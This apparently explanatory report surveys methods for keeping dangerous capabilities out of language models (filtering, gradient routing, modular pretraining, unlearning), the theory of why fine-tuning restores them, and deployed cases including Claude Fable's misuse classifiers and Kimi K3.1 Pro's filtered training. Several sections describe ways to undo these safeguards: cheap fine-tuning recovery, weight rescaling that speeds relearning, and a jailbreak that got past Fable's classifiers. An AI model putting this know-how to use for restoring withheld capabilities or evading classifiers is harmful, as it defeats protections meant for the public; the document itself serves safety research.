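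The ratio is large partly because the figure for filtering is so low. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to teach much medicine. The filtered model had probably learned some medicine from documents that the filter kept. It may also have been learning how PubMed papers are written, since any improvement at predicting them counted on the test, and the unfiltered model had no such practice. The methods differed less on medical exam questions. DETER stayed ahead of document filtering until the end of the longest attack, but by then token filtering had caught up with DETER.

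A model's performance on release can be a misleading guide to how well a capability has been suppressed. Training software keeps a running record of recent adjustments to the weights and uses it to calculate the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the model appeared to lose almost all its knowledge of medicine, but most of this effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and its knowledge of biology was badly damaged. With separate records, the suppression looked weaker on release but lasted at least as well.

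Glarou and Jaggi also tried six more elaborate ways of suppressing the subject, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between durability and general ability. Starting the suppression 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, instead of at the beginning, made the models somewhat harder to retrain but harmed their performance in biology more at all three sizes compared. Fine-tuning undid the suppression in every model, returning its error to the unfiltered model's level, and even the most resistant model needed only 0.010 per cent as many tokens as its pretraining.

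### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering the training data withholds knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wants to sell a version with the knowledge to hospitals and a version without it to the public would have to pretrain a separate model for each. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others proposed in 2024, is a way to get several versions from one training run. A gradient is the set of adjustments to the model's weights computed from each piece of training text. The developer routes the adjustments from sensitive text to a chosen part of the network, and can delete that part later.

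Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that reserves a small share of every layer for the sensitive subject. Training then depends on the label of the text:

- Text on the sensitive subject may change only the reserved weights.
- Text that is clearly on other subjects passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
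- Text with no confident label changes everything, as in normal training.

At the end of training, the developer copies the model and sets the copy's reserved weights to zero, so only the original has the capability.

Surprisingly, gradient routing tolerates missing labels. If a filter overlooks a virology paper, the model learns from it in the normal way. With gradient routing, the reserved weights have already specialised in virology by the time the model is trained on many of the overlooked papers, so those papers mostly strengthen the same weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it,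 which means that less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network.

They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined biology to the reserved part. Retraining the reduced model to normal performance took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for a model trained with a strict filter that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million tokens for a model trained with a filter that excluded only biology, and 13 million for one treated with RMU. Gradient routing made training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient, and its small lead over the narrower filter may be partly because the model was slightly worse at everything.

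*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers added four small modules to each layer of a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Text on each subject always trained that subject's module and only sometimes trained the shared core. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, which gives sixteen versions of the model. Training separate filtered models to match even the five versions the researchers compared would have cost five times as much.

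The versions with modules switched off performed about as well as the corresponding filtered models, on the subjects they kept and on those they lost. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the modular model did better. On the subjects it was supposed to have lost, it predicted text only as well as an unfiltered model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for the filtered model. Even 60 per cent represents considerable skill, but small models owe much of their skill on any subject to a general command of language, which would explain the high figure. In the experiments with full labels, performance on the lost subjects fell further behind as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

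Roland and colleagues also pretrained one model on filtered data and then trained a small, detachable add-on for each subject. This simpler arrangement did almost as well in many of these tests, but the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active, which the built-in modules did not. The researchers do not know whether either arrangement would still work after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training changes weights throughout the network, so it might spread the confined knowledge or leave it less clearly separated from the rest of the model.

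For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. Downloaders would then be in much the same position as Saudi Arabia, whose F-15S radar lacked the American mapping software while the United States kept the full version. However, anyone with suitable text can train the missing subject back into a model, whereas the Saudis could not easily write the missing code.

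### The recovery cost

These experiments give enough information to work out the recovery cost as a share of pretraining. Training a given model takes about the same computation per token at every stage, so for the models of O'Brien and colleagues it is enough to divide the tokens:

300 million ÷ 550 billion = about 0.05 per cent

The share is nearly the same when measured in chip time. Pretraining took about 15,600 chip-hours and one fine-tuning run took about 10, or 0.06 per cent as much. If the filtered models had not fully recovered by the end of the attack, the share needed for full recovery would be higher.

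For the largest protein model, the pretraining computation has to come from a standard approximation, which allows six operations for each weight and each token:

6 × 3 billion weights × 315 billion tokens = about 5,700 exaFLOPs

14 ÷ 5,700 = about 0.2 per cent

24 ÷ 5,700 = about 0.4 per cent

The other studies produce a wide range of results.

| Model and safeguard | Needed to recover | Used in pretraining | Share |
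|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering | 300 million tokens | 550 billion tokens | 0.05% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 5,700 exaFLOPs | 0.2–0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering, largest model | 0.10 million tokens | 20.6 billion tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER, largest model | 2.09 million tokens | 20.6 billion tokens | 0.010% |
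| Shilov and colleagues, gradient routing | 92 million tokens | 3.7 billion tokens | 2.5% |

The last figure counts only biology text. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of other text during fine-tuning, so the share of computation was about 5 per cent.

Most of the spread probably comes from differences in the tests. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia data, or about 137 million tokens. The retrained model therefore needed two-thirds as much biology as the unfiltered model was trained on, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the filtered model only had to match an unfiltered model on a type of text that neither had been trained on. These percentages are more useful for comparing safeguards within one study than for ranking the studies.

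All of them are still small, even compared with the F-15E, which cost about 6 per cent of the original F-15's development budget after adjusting for inflation.

#### Does the share fall as models grow?

Researchers disagree about whether larger models need a larger or smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover a withheld capability. The answer matters because leading models are much larger than any tested in these experiments. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose, from about 0.1–0.16 per cent at 150 million weights to 0.33–0.37 per cent at 650 million. At 3 billion it was 0.2–0.4 per cent, so there was no clear rise between their two largest models.

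The two findings may not conflict. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, in proportion to their size, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If a larger model needs somewhat more text to recover, that text as a share of pretraining data rises when the pretraining data stays fixed, but can fall when the pretraining data grows faster than the text needed. The two groups also used different kinds of data, which might matter too, but nobody has tested this.

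The figures from Glarou and Jaggi, who also increased the data with model size, fit this explanation. With document filtering alone, the number of tokens needed for recovery barely changed between their smallest and largest models, while the pretraining data grew ninefold. As a share of the pretraining data, the tokens needed fell by a factor of about twelve. With DETER, that share varied between 0.010 and 0.017 per cent with no steady trend. Roland and colleagues report that larger models resisted retraining better, but they fine-tuned every model on the same half-million tokens, so the attack was weaker relative to the larger models' training.

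If a developer relies on filtering alone and expands its data along with its models, the share will probably fall, though the absolute cost could still rise. In the protein models, the cost rose from a few cents or less to as much as $79, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle in much larger models.

#### The price of the data

All of these calculations assume that the restorer already has the right text, and leaving it out can change the result completely. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good material for retraining might cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $4 per chip-hour, pretraining one of their models cost about $62,500. If the restorer had to spend $20,000 on data, the recovery cost would be:

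($20,000 + $50) ÷ $62,500 = about 32 per cent

The same $20,000 would be 0.02 per cent of the cost of training a $100 million model. The price of data therefore protects a large model no better than a small one, but it may stop someone who has only a few hundred dollars to spend on restoring the capability.

The difficulty of obtaining the data also varies by subject. Maiwald and colleagues paid nothing for their sequences, because most of the relevant protein data is public. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble than published papers, and O'Brien and colleagues say little is known about how the effort of collecting it relates to the capability it would restore. One result from the protein models suggests that controlling data could help. When a filter removed only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, so training on related viruses had not made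 up for the missing data. Someone who lacked the data for a particular group therefore could not count on the model's training on related viruses to restore the capability.

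## What theory says about whether a capability is gone

In most of these experiments, retraining restored the subject, whether the developer had tried to erase it after training or had kept it out from the start. The two results need different explanations, because a subject the developer tried to erase may still be in the weights, while an excluded one should not be. They also raise the question of what it means for a model to lack a capability.

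Researchers have no agreed answer. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), they mostly credit a model with a capability if it does well on tasks of some type, and they settle disagreements informally. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that nobody has properly examined the notion, although regulators increasingly rely on it. There are at least three things that "gone" could mean:

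- The model never shows the capability.
- The weights hold no information about it.
- Nobody can make the model acquire it cheaply.

An aircraft can meet one of these conditions but not another. American squadrons rarely used the F-15C's bombing mode, though it was in the aircraft's computer all along. The radar of the Saudi F-15S lacked the ground-mapping code, but the United States could have added it at very little cost per aircraft.

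The behavioural meaning is the easiest to test. Formally, a model f has a capability g over a set of inputs A if f(x) ≈ g(x) for the inputs x in A. The definition specifies a set because we still say that an adding circuit built for 8-bit numbers can add, even though it fails on longer ones. But a tester can try only some of the inputs, and an untested prompt may still elicit the capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* offers the alternative of identifying a capability with a computation inside the model, whether or not its result reaches the output.

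### A thin wrapper over intact machinery

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition based on a model's internal activity. A model has a capability if a simple linear formula, applied to the activity of some layer, gives the right answer for every relevant input. Under this definition, a model can have a capability that it never shows.

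The researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning deletes an old capability, covers it with a small change, or strengthens a different one. Nobody knows exactly which capabilities an ordinary language model had before fine-tuning, so they used artificial models. They built some by compiling a known program into the weights, and trained others on strings of letters generated by an invented grammar.

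In the main task, a model learned during pretraining to count the letter *a* in a string and was then fine-tuned to count *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper.

Evidence from inside the model suggests that it did take this shortcut. Deleting 5 to 15 of its units restored much of its ability to count *a* and made it worse at counting *b*. A linear formula could still recover the number of *a*s from the intermediate layers. When the researchers retrained the model to count *a*, it took about 3,000 steps to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 4,500 for a model that had started out counting *b*. If the model had practised counting both letters in pretraining, it took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

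If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, retraining should restore the capability quickly, because the early layers still produce the count and retraining only has to remove the "plus one". This prediction depends on the fine-tuning having been gentle. When fine-tuning made larger adjustments to the weights and no shortcut was available, it sometimes changed the underlying computation as well.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned models not to write plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again, and compared them with a control model whose pretraining included no twists. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 56 and 44 per cent, and the control 31 per cent. After 3,000 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 75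 and 81 per cent, and the control at 81 per cent. So the fine-tuned models regained the capability sooner than the control learned it, but the control caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small number of stories. Prediction error on stories with twists is better evidence, and the control's error stayed higher than that of the models that had once been able to write them.

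All this is a reading of experiments on small models, and counting letters is a long way from virology. Xiao and colleagues, who found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's activity and that retraining soon reverses those changes, offer something closer to a derivation. Under their assumptions:

share of the change reversed in a component ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the component's variance across texts, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90 per cent of the change in a dominant component, it reverses only about 2 per cent in a component with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the network's outputs change linearly with small changes in the weights, and that the retraining text has the same dominant components as the forgotten text. Both assumptions hold only roughly for real networks.

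### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of fine-tuning to the amount of data it uses. They use the term "elasticity" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour.

Their main theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to record it, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits a body of text. There are three bodies of text in the theorem: a very large one for pretraining, a much smaller one for teaching the model to behave, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the last grows, the fit to both of the others gets worse, but at very different rates:

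rate of worsening on the behaviour data ≈ constant × (size of pretraining data ÷ size of behaviour data) × rate of worsening on the pretraining data

If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and its behaviour training uses 100 million, the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger. The paper compares the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. When they are pulled, the weak spring stretches a lot and the stiff one very little.

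The proof needs strong assumptions. It replaces the network with an ideal compressor that records how often each sequence of tokens occurs, up to a fixed length. The three bodies of text must be independent, and the frequencies in all of them must follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main theoretical limitation. Another limitation, arguably as serious, is that the compressor receives all three texts pooled together, so the order of training has no effect, whereas a real model is trained on them one after another.

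In the theorem, the fit to the pretraining data also gets slightly worse, so the claim that models go *back* to their earlier behaviour depends on experiments. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had trained on the largest number of positive reviews turned negative fastest, then levelled off, and ended up the most negative. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when the negative reviews came first, so it isn't limited to good behaviour.

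These results are suggestive, but the extra positive training may only have made the models more sensitive to whether a review was positive or negative. That would make them easier to train in either direction, even if they had no tendency to return to their pretrained behavior.

### No information, and still quick to learn

If a wrapper or an elastic pull explains why unlearning fails, the obvious remedy is to make sure that the weights contain nothing to revive. Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning rests on that idea, which they express as mutual information. The quantity has a simple definition:

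I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. Suppose A is a baker's secret ingredient, one of four equally likely spices, so H(A) is 2 bits. The mutual information between the spice and a model's weights is 2 bits if the spice can be determined from the weights, and zero if the weights provide no information about it.

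*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect data filtering leaves zero information about the forbidden documents in the weights. The argument assumes that the permitted and forbidden documents are drawn independently, and that the developer discards every forbidden document and trains on the rest. The weights then depend only on the permitted documents, the starting values and the randomness of training. None of these depends on which forbidden documents were drawn, so even a perfect reader of the weights would learn nothing about them.

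This theorem concerns only the particular documents that were excluded, so the weights can still contain a great deal that helps with the subject. The independence is also an idealisation. In practice, permitted papers cite and summarise excluded ones, and filters miss things, so a filtered model probably holds a little information about what its developer left out.

Removing everything a model knows about a subject does not limit how fast it can learn the subject later. Rosati and colleagues measure this speed as recovery time, the smallest number of training steps after which the model's error on the forbidden task falls below a chosen level. A guaranteed minimum recovery time has to hold for the fastest method an attacker can use. They give a toy case in which perfect removal guarantees almost nothing about recovery time.

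The toy model has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by a × b. The forbidden task is to repeat the input, so a × b has to equal 1. The developer sets a to zero before releasing the model, so the output is zero for every input and gives no information about the right answer. An attacker then takes one step of ordinary training, with a step size of 1, to reduce the error ½(a × b − 1)².

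| a at release | b at release | a × b at release | a × b after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the top row has learned the task perfectly. The one in the middle row has barely begun to learn it, and the one in the bottom row never will by this kind of training, although an attacker could set its weights directly. On release, all three behave identically and contain no information about the task. A guarantee based only on that information would have to hold for the model in the top row too, so it could not rule out learning the task in a single step.

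The paper also describes a case in which the information stays at its maximum while the behaviour nearly vanishes. A model has one weight, which starts at zero and moves halfway towards the label of each training example. A coin toss sets one example's label to 1 or −1, and all the other labels are 0. If the coin-toss example comes last, the weight ends at plus or minus 0.5. If five others follow it, the weight ends at about plus or minus 0.016. A test of behaviour would barely detect the second value, but its sign still identifies the result of the coin toss with certainty.

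In real models too, holding more information about excluded text does not seem to guarantee faster recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method trains a model *against* some of the medical documents that a filter has removed, so its weights depend on those documents, unlike the weights of a model that only skips them. The suppressed model must therefore hold more information about the excluded text, yet it needed far more medical text to recover than the model that skipped it.

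### The Deep Ignorance models again

Rosati and colleagues then took two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, the study that filtered biology out of pretraining, and changed how fast they learn without changing what they do. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer multiplies two sets of weights called queries and keys. Multiplying every query weight by 8 and dividing every key weight by 8 leaves the product unchanged, so the model gives the same answers to every prompt. The change takes one pass through the file and needs no data. But training adjusts the two sets separately, and the effect of each adjustment depends on the scale of the other set, as in the toy model.

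The researchers trained each version on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions, in 293 steps, and held out another 100. They repeated each run three times with the training questions in a different order.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Score on training questions | Score on held-back questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
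| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model's training data included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues infer from this that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for scaling.

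That claim goes further than the table supports. On the held-back questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still trailed by six points. With 100 questions and three runs, that gap could be real or due to chance. The team also never tried speeding up the unfiltered model, though their own rule is to compare the fastest version of each. A rescaled unfiltered model might pull ahead again. Some of the models' gains over 293 steps may also have come from exam technique, such as picking the longest answer.

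The paper claims less than its headline suggests. Its conclusion about the two models applies only to these runs and this amount of training. The exact effect of rescaling holds for plain gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis. The paper describes its result as a limit on what information alone can certify, and accepts that filtering or unlearning may still slow an attacker in practice.

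O'Brien and colleagues tested much longer fine-tuning on scientific papers, so the reanalysis does not directly overturn their finding. But it shows that an attacker can easily change the speed of recovery, and that a safeguard's measured durability may partly reflect arbitrary scaling. In a single run on BERT-Tiny, a small model from which the team had removed a skill, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover the skill from 280 to 25.

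### The argument from shared skills

The toy model learned in one step because everything except the final connection was already in place. Something similar may happen in a large model that is competent at everything except the forbidden subject.

Suppose a developer removes every trace of Roman numerals from the training data. The letters are an arbitrary convention, so the model can't infer from anything else it learned that L means 50 rather than 500. To read the numerals from 1 to 3,999, it needs the values of seven letters and the rule that the values are added, except that a letter before a larger one is subtracted. XIV is 10 − 1 + 5, or 14. A model that can already add and subtract lacks eight facts, while a model with no arithmetic might have to memorise all 3,999 numerals separately.

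8 ÷ 3,999 = 0.2 per cent

In practice fine-tuning would take more than eight examples, but the filter has removed only the eight facts. The model can still do the arithmetic, which makes up most of the capability, because the developer wanted to keep that skill.

Now suppose the developer withholds the birthdays of 3,999 people instead. The model can't work them out from arithmetic or anything else it knows, so anyone who wants to restore them has to supply every one. Because of shared skills, filtering works poorly on subjects that follow rules but well on lists of arbitrary facts. Dangerous subjects presumably contain both, in proportions that nobody has measured. This is partly consistent with the view of O'Brien and colleagues that filtering suits precise knowledge found in few documents, but a subject can be rare in the data and still be easy to work out from common skills.

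Rosati and colleagues have some direct evidence. They taught BERT-Tiny to sort news stories by topic, then scrubbed its ability to recognise two of the topics. The scrubbed model took about 252 steps to relearn them. A copy with the same general pretraining, but no training in sorting news, took about 75. A model with random weights had not learned them after 1,000. General pretraining clearly helped a great deal, even in a model with no erased skill. The comparison with the scrubbed model is harder to interpret, since the copy with only general pretraining was also much worse at the topics the scrubbed model had kept. BERT's original training text may also have included similar stories.

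Some results from larger models fit the argument less well. In the gradient-routing experiments on Wikipedia, a model trained with biology filtered out needed nearly as much biology text to catch up as a model trained with medicine, chemistry and environmental science filtered out too. If neighbouring subjects supplied most of the shared skills, removing them should have made more difference. Perhaps the useful skills are more general, such as a command of English, or perhaps a model of that size had not learned enough chemistry for it to matter.

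### What the accounts predict

| Account | Support | Prediction for unlearning | Prediction for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Experiments on small models | Quick revival | No old machinery to revive |
| Elasticity | Theorem about an ideal compressor; experiments | Unrelated training wears it away | No earlier behaviour to return to |
| Zero information | Theorem with a counterexample | No guaranteed delay, even after perfect erasure | No guaranteed delay |
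| Shared skills | Argument; a few experiments | Cheap recovery even after perfect erasure, if the subject follows rules | Cheap for rules, costly for arbitrary facts |

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a good test of the first two accounts because it teaches nothing about the forbidden subject. Both predict that it will undo unlearning but not filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia, it undid circuit breaking, the method applied after training, but not filtering.

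On the wrapper account, unlearning should also add little to a filtered model, since an attacker can soon remove the wrapper. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, adding RMU to filtering increased the amount of medical text needed for recovery by only about half. But suppressing the subject throughout pretraining did far better than either. Casper and colleagues had suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers ran them during pretraining. None of the four accounts explains why suppression during pretraining did better, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models contain less medical knowledge or organise it differently.

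The accounts lead to different predictions about fine-tuning on the forbidden subject itself. If unlearned models recover quickly because fine-tuning revives old machinery, filtered models should recover much more slowly. If recovery depends mostly on shared skills, the gap should be modest and should shrink as models become more competent. The measured advantage of filtering varies too widely between studies to show which account is right. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed slightly less text to recover than their smallest, which is the direction the shared-skills account predicts. A sharper test would withhold both a rule-governed subject and a list of arbitrary facts from the same series of models. If recovery depends mostly on shared skills, the subject should become easier to restore as the models grow, while the list should stay about as hard.

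## AI systems released with a capability withheld

The largest model in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026 after removing security material from its training, has roughly 400 times as many. Several developers have withheld a capability from a model that the public can use, so there is some evidence about these limits at full scale. This evidence is less complete than the experimental evidence, because a company releasing a product seldom trains a second version without the restriction for comparison and has little reason to publish that version's scores.

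### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic said at the launch that both are the same underlying model. Fable has an extra layer of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which competitors train their own models on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

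Fable's weights still contain the withheld capability, so Anthropic can restore it with almost no effort. It can also do so for one customer and one subject at a time, which ordinary data filtering does not allow. At launch, Anthropic was planning a programme in which selected biologists would use Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

How much a Fable user loses depends on the model that takes over. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests passed to it. That seems too strong. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 scored 40 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5. However, Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards.

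Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in its tests. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to get around the classifiers.

Anthropic found that the block was triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable performed almost exactly like Mythos 5. But the classifiers covered most requests in biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, so a biochemist would have been given the weaker model very often. Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the safeguards too broad so that it could release the model sooner.

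### How the block held up

A customer who wants the blocked capability needs a jailbreak. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to look for one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first attempt. Another outside group tried single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

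Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the American government responded on 12 June, three days after the launch, with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

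Fortune (2026) wrote that the bypass exposed the underlying cyber capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic denied this because several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same work, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It said the Amazon team had reached only a safety margin, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution.

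Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report did not require an unusually capable model. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder problems that Haiku could not solve. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in judging the problem minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

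The episode shows how differently an access block and a limit in the weights hold up over time. Anthropic repaired this block in less than three weeks, and the repair covered every user at once, which is impossible once the weights are public. But the model still has the whole capability, so one universal jailbreak could release most of it without retraining. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attacker in the process. For that purpose it keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days. The limit therefore depends on continued monitoring by Anthropic, much as the limits on the Saudi F-15s lasted only as long as the United States chose to maintain them.

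Anthropic has kept this arrangement so far. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, from September, describes them as two configurations of one model, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the current pair the same way. More people probably have access to Mythos, the fuller version, because organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for it through verification programmes that Anthropic recently expanded.

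### Claude Opus 4.7 and a reduction without a number

Two months before Fable, Anthropic had tried both to make a model worse at hacking and to block requests. It released that model, Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, a week after announcing that it would restrict an earlier and stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.7 announcement that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning efforts to reduce the model's cyber capabilities while keeping its other capabilities roughly the same.

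Anthropic didn't explain the method or report a measured effect in the announcement. It did say that Opus 4.7 was less advanced in cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general, so it would probably have been behind anyway. Isolating the effect would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction. Without one, it would help to know whether Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview by more in cybersecurity than in related subjects such as ordinary programming.

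The Amazon report provides a little indirect evidence. Opus 4.7 was among the models that could reproduce the report's demonstration, so whatever Anthropic did in training left at least some routine security skill in place. Haiku 4.5 could reproduce it too, so the test was easy and doesn't show whether the reduction affected more advanced skills.

Besides reducing the capability, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and it invited security professionals with legitimate work to apply for access through a verification programme. It described the release as a rehearsal for a broad launch of models as strong as Mythos Preview. At that launch, Anthropic emphasised the safeguards and advertised the capability behind them as the strongest of any model in the world. This approach makes commercial sense for a company that keeps its weights private, because it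 can offer the capability to defenders and refuse it to others, which it could not do if it had weakened the model itself.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI could not use a block in this way, because it was about to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of further training. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own website on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

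*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did about hacking. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as further training increased. It traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

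Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and one from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek.

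| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5 |

The removal cost the model 9.5 points. As a share of what the further training would otherwise have added, that is:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 = about 17 per cent

So the filter took away about a sixth of the gain, and the released model still kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points.

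This way of counting may understate the filter's effect, because the unfiltered version was already close to the top of the scale. With the filter, the share of tasks the model could not solve doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the gap. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the unfiltered version would succeed on about 54 per cent of single attempts, the released model on 42 per cent and K3 on 13 per cent. The filter would then have removed more than a quarter of the gain, though this is only a rough check because real tasks vary in difficulty. Most of the improvement remained on each of these measures.

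#### Why the filter removed so little

Moonshot began work on K3.1 Pro after K3 had finished pretraining, so whatever K3 had learned about security from the pretraining text was still in its weights. Moonshot's filter kept out only further training on the subject. In the experiments where filtering worked best, researchers removed the subject from the training data before the model had learned anything.

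Shared skills may explain the rest. Someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it already knows much of what they need to break it, and Moonshot deliberately kept the programming tasks. If general programming skill produced most of the 47.7 points, removing every security document would have made little further difference. But the filter may instead have missed a lot of relevant material, or the extra training may have drawn out security knowledge that K3 already had. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed only one thing.

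K3's own low score may have a different explanation. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that in July 2026 British and American government testers gave K3 32.2 per cent for cyber capability, against an average of 76.2 for the best American models. NIST, the American standards agency, cautions that K3's score came only from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench and is less certain than the others. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot might have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking, and the block would have accidentally filtered K3's training data.

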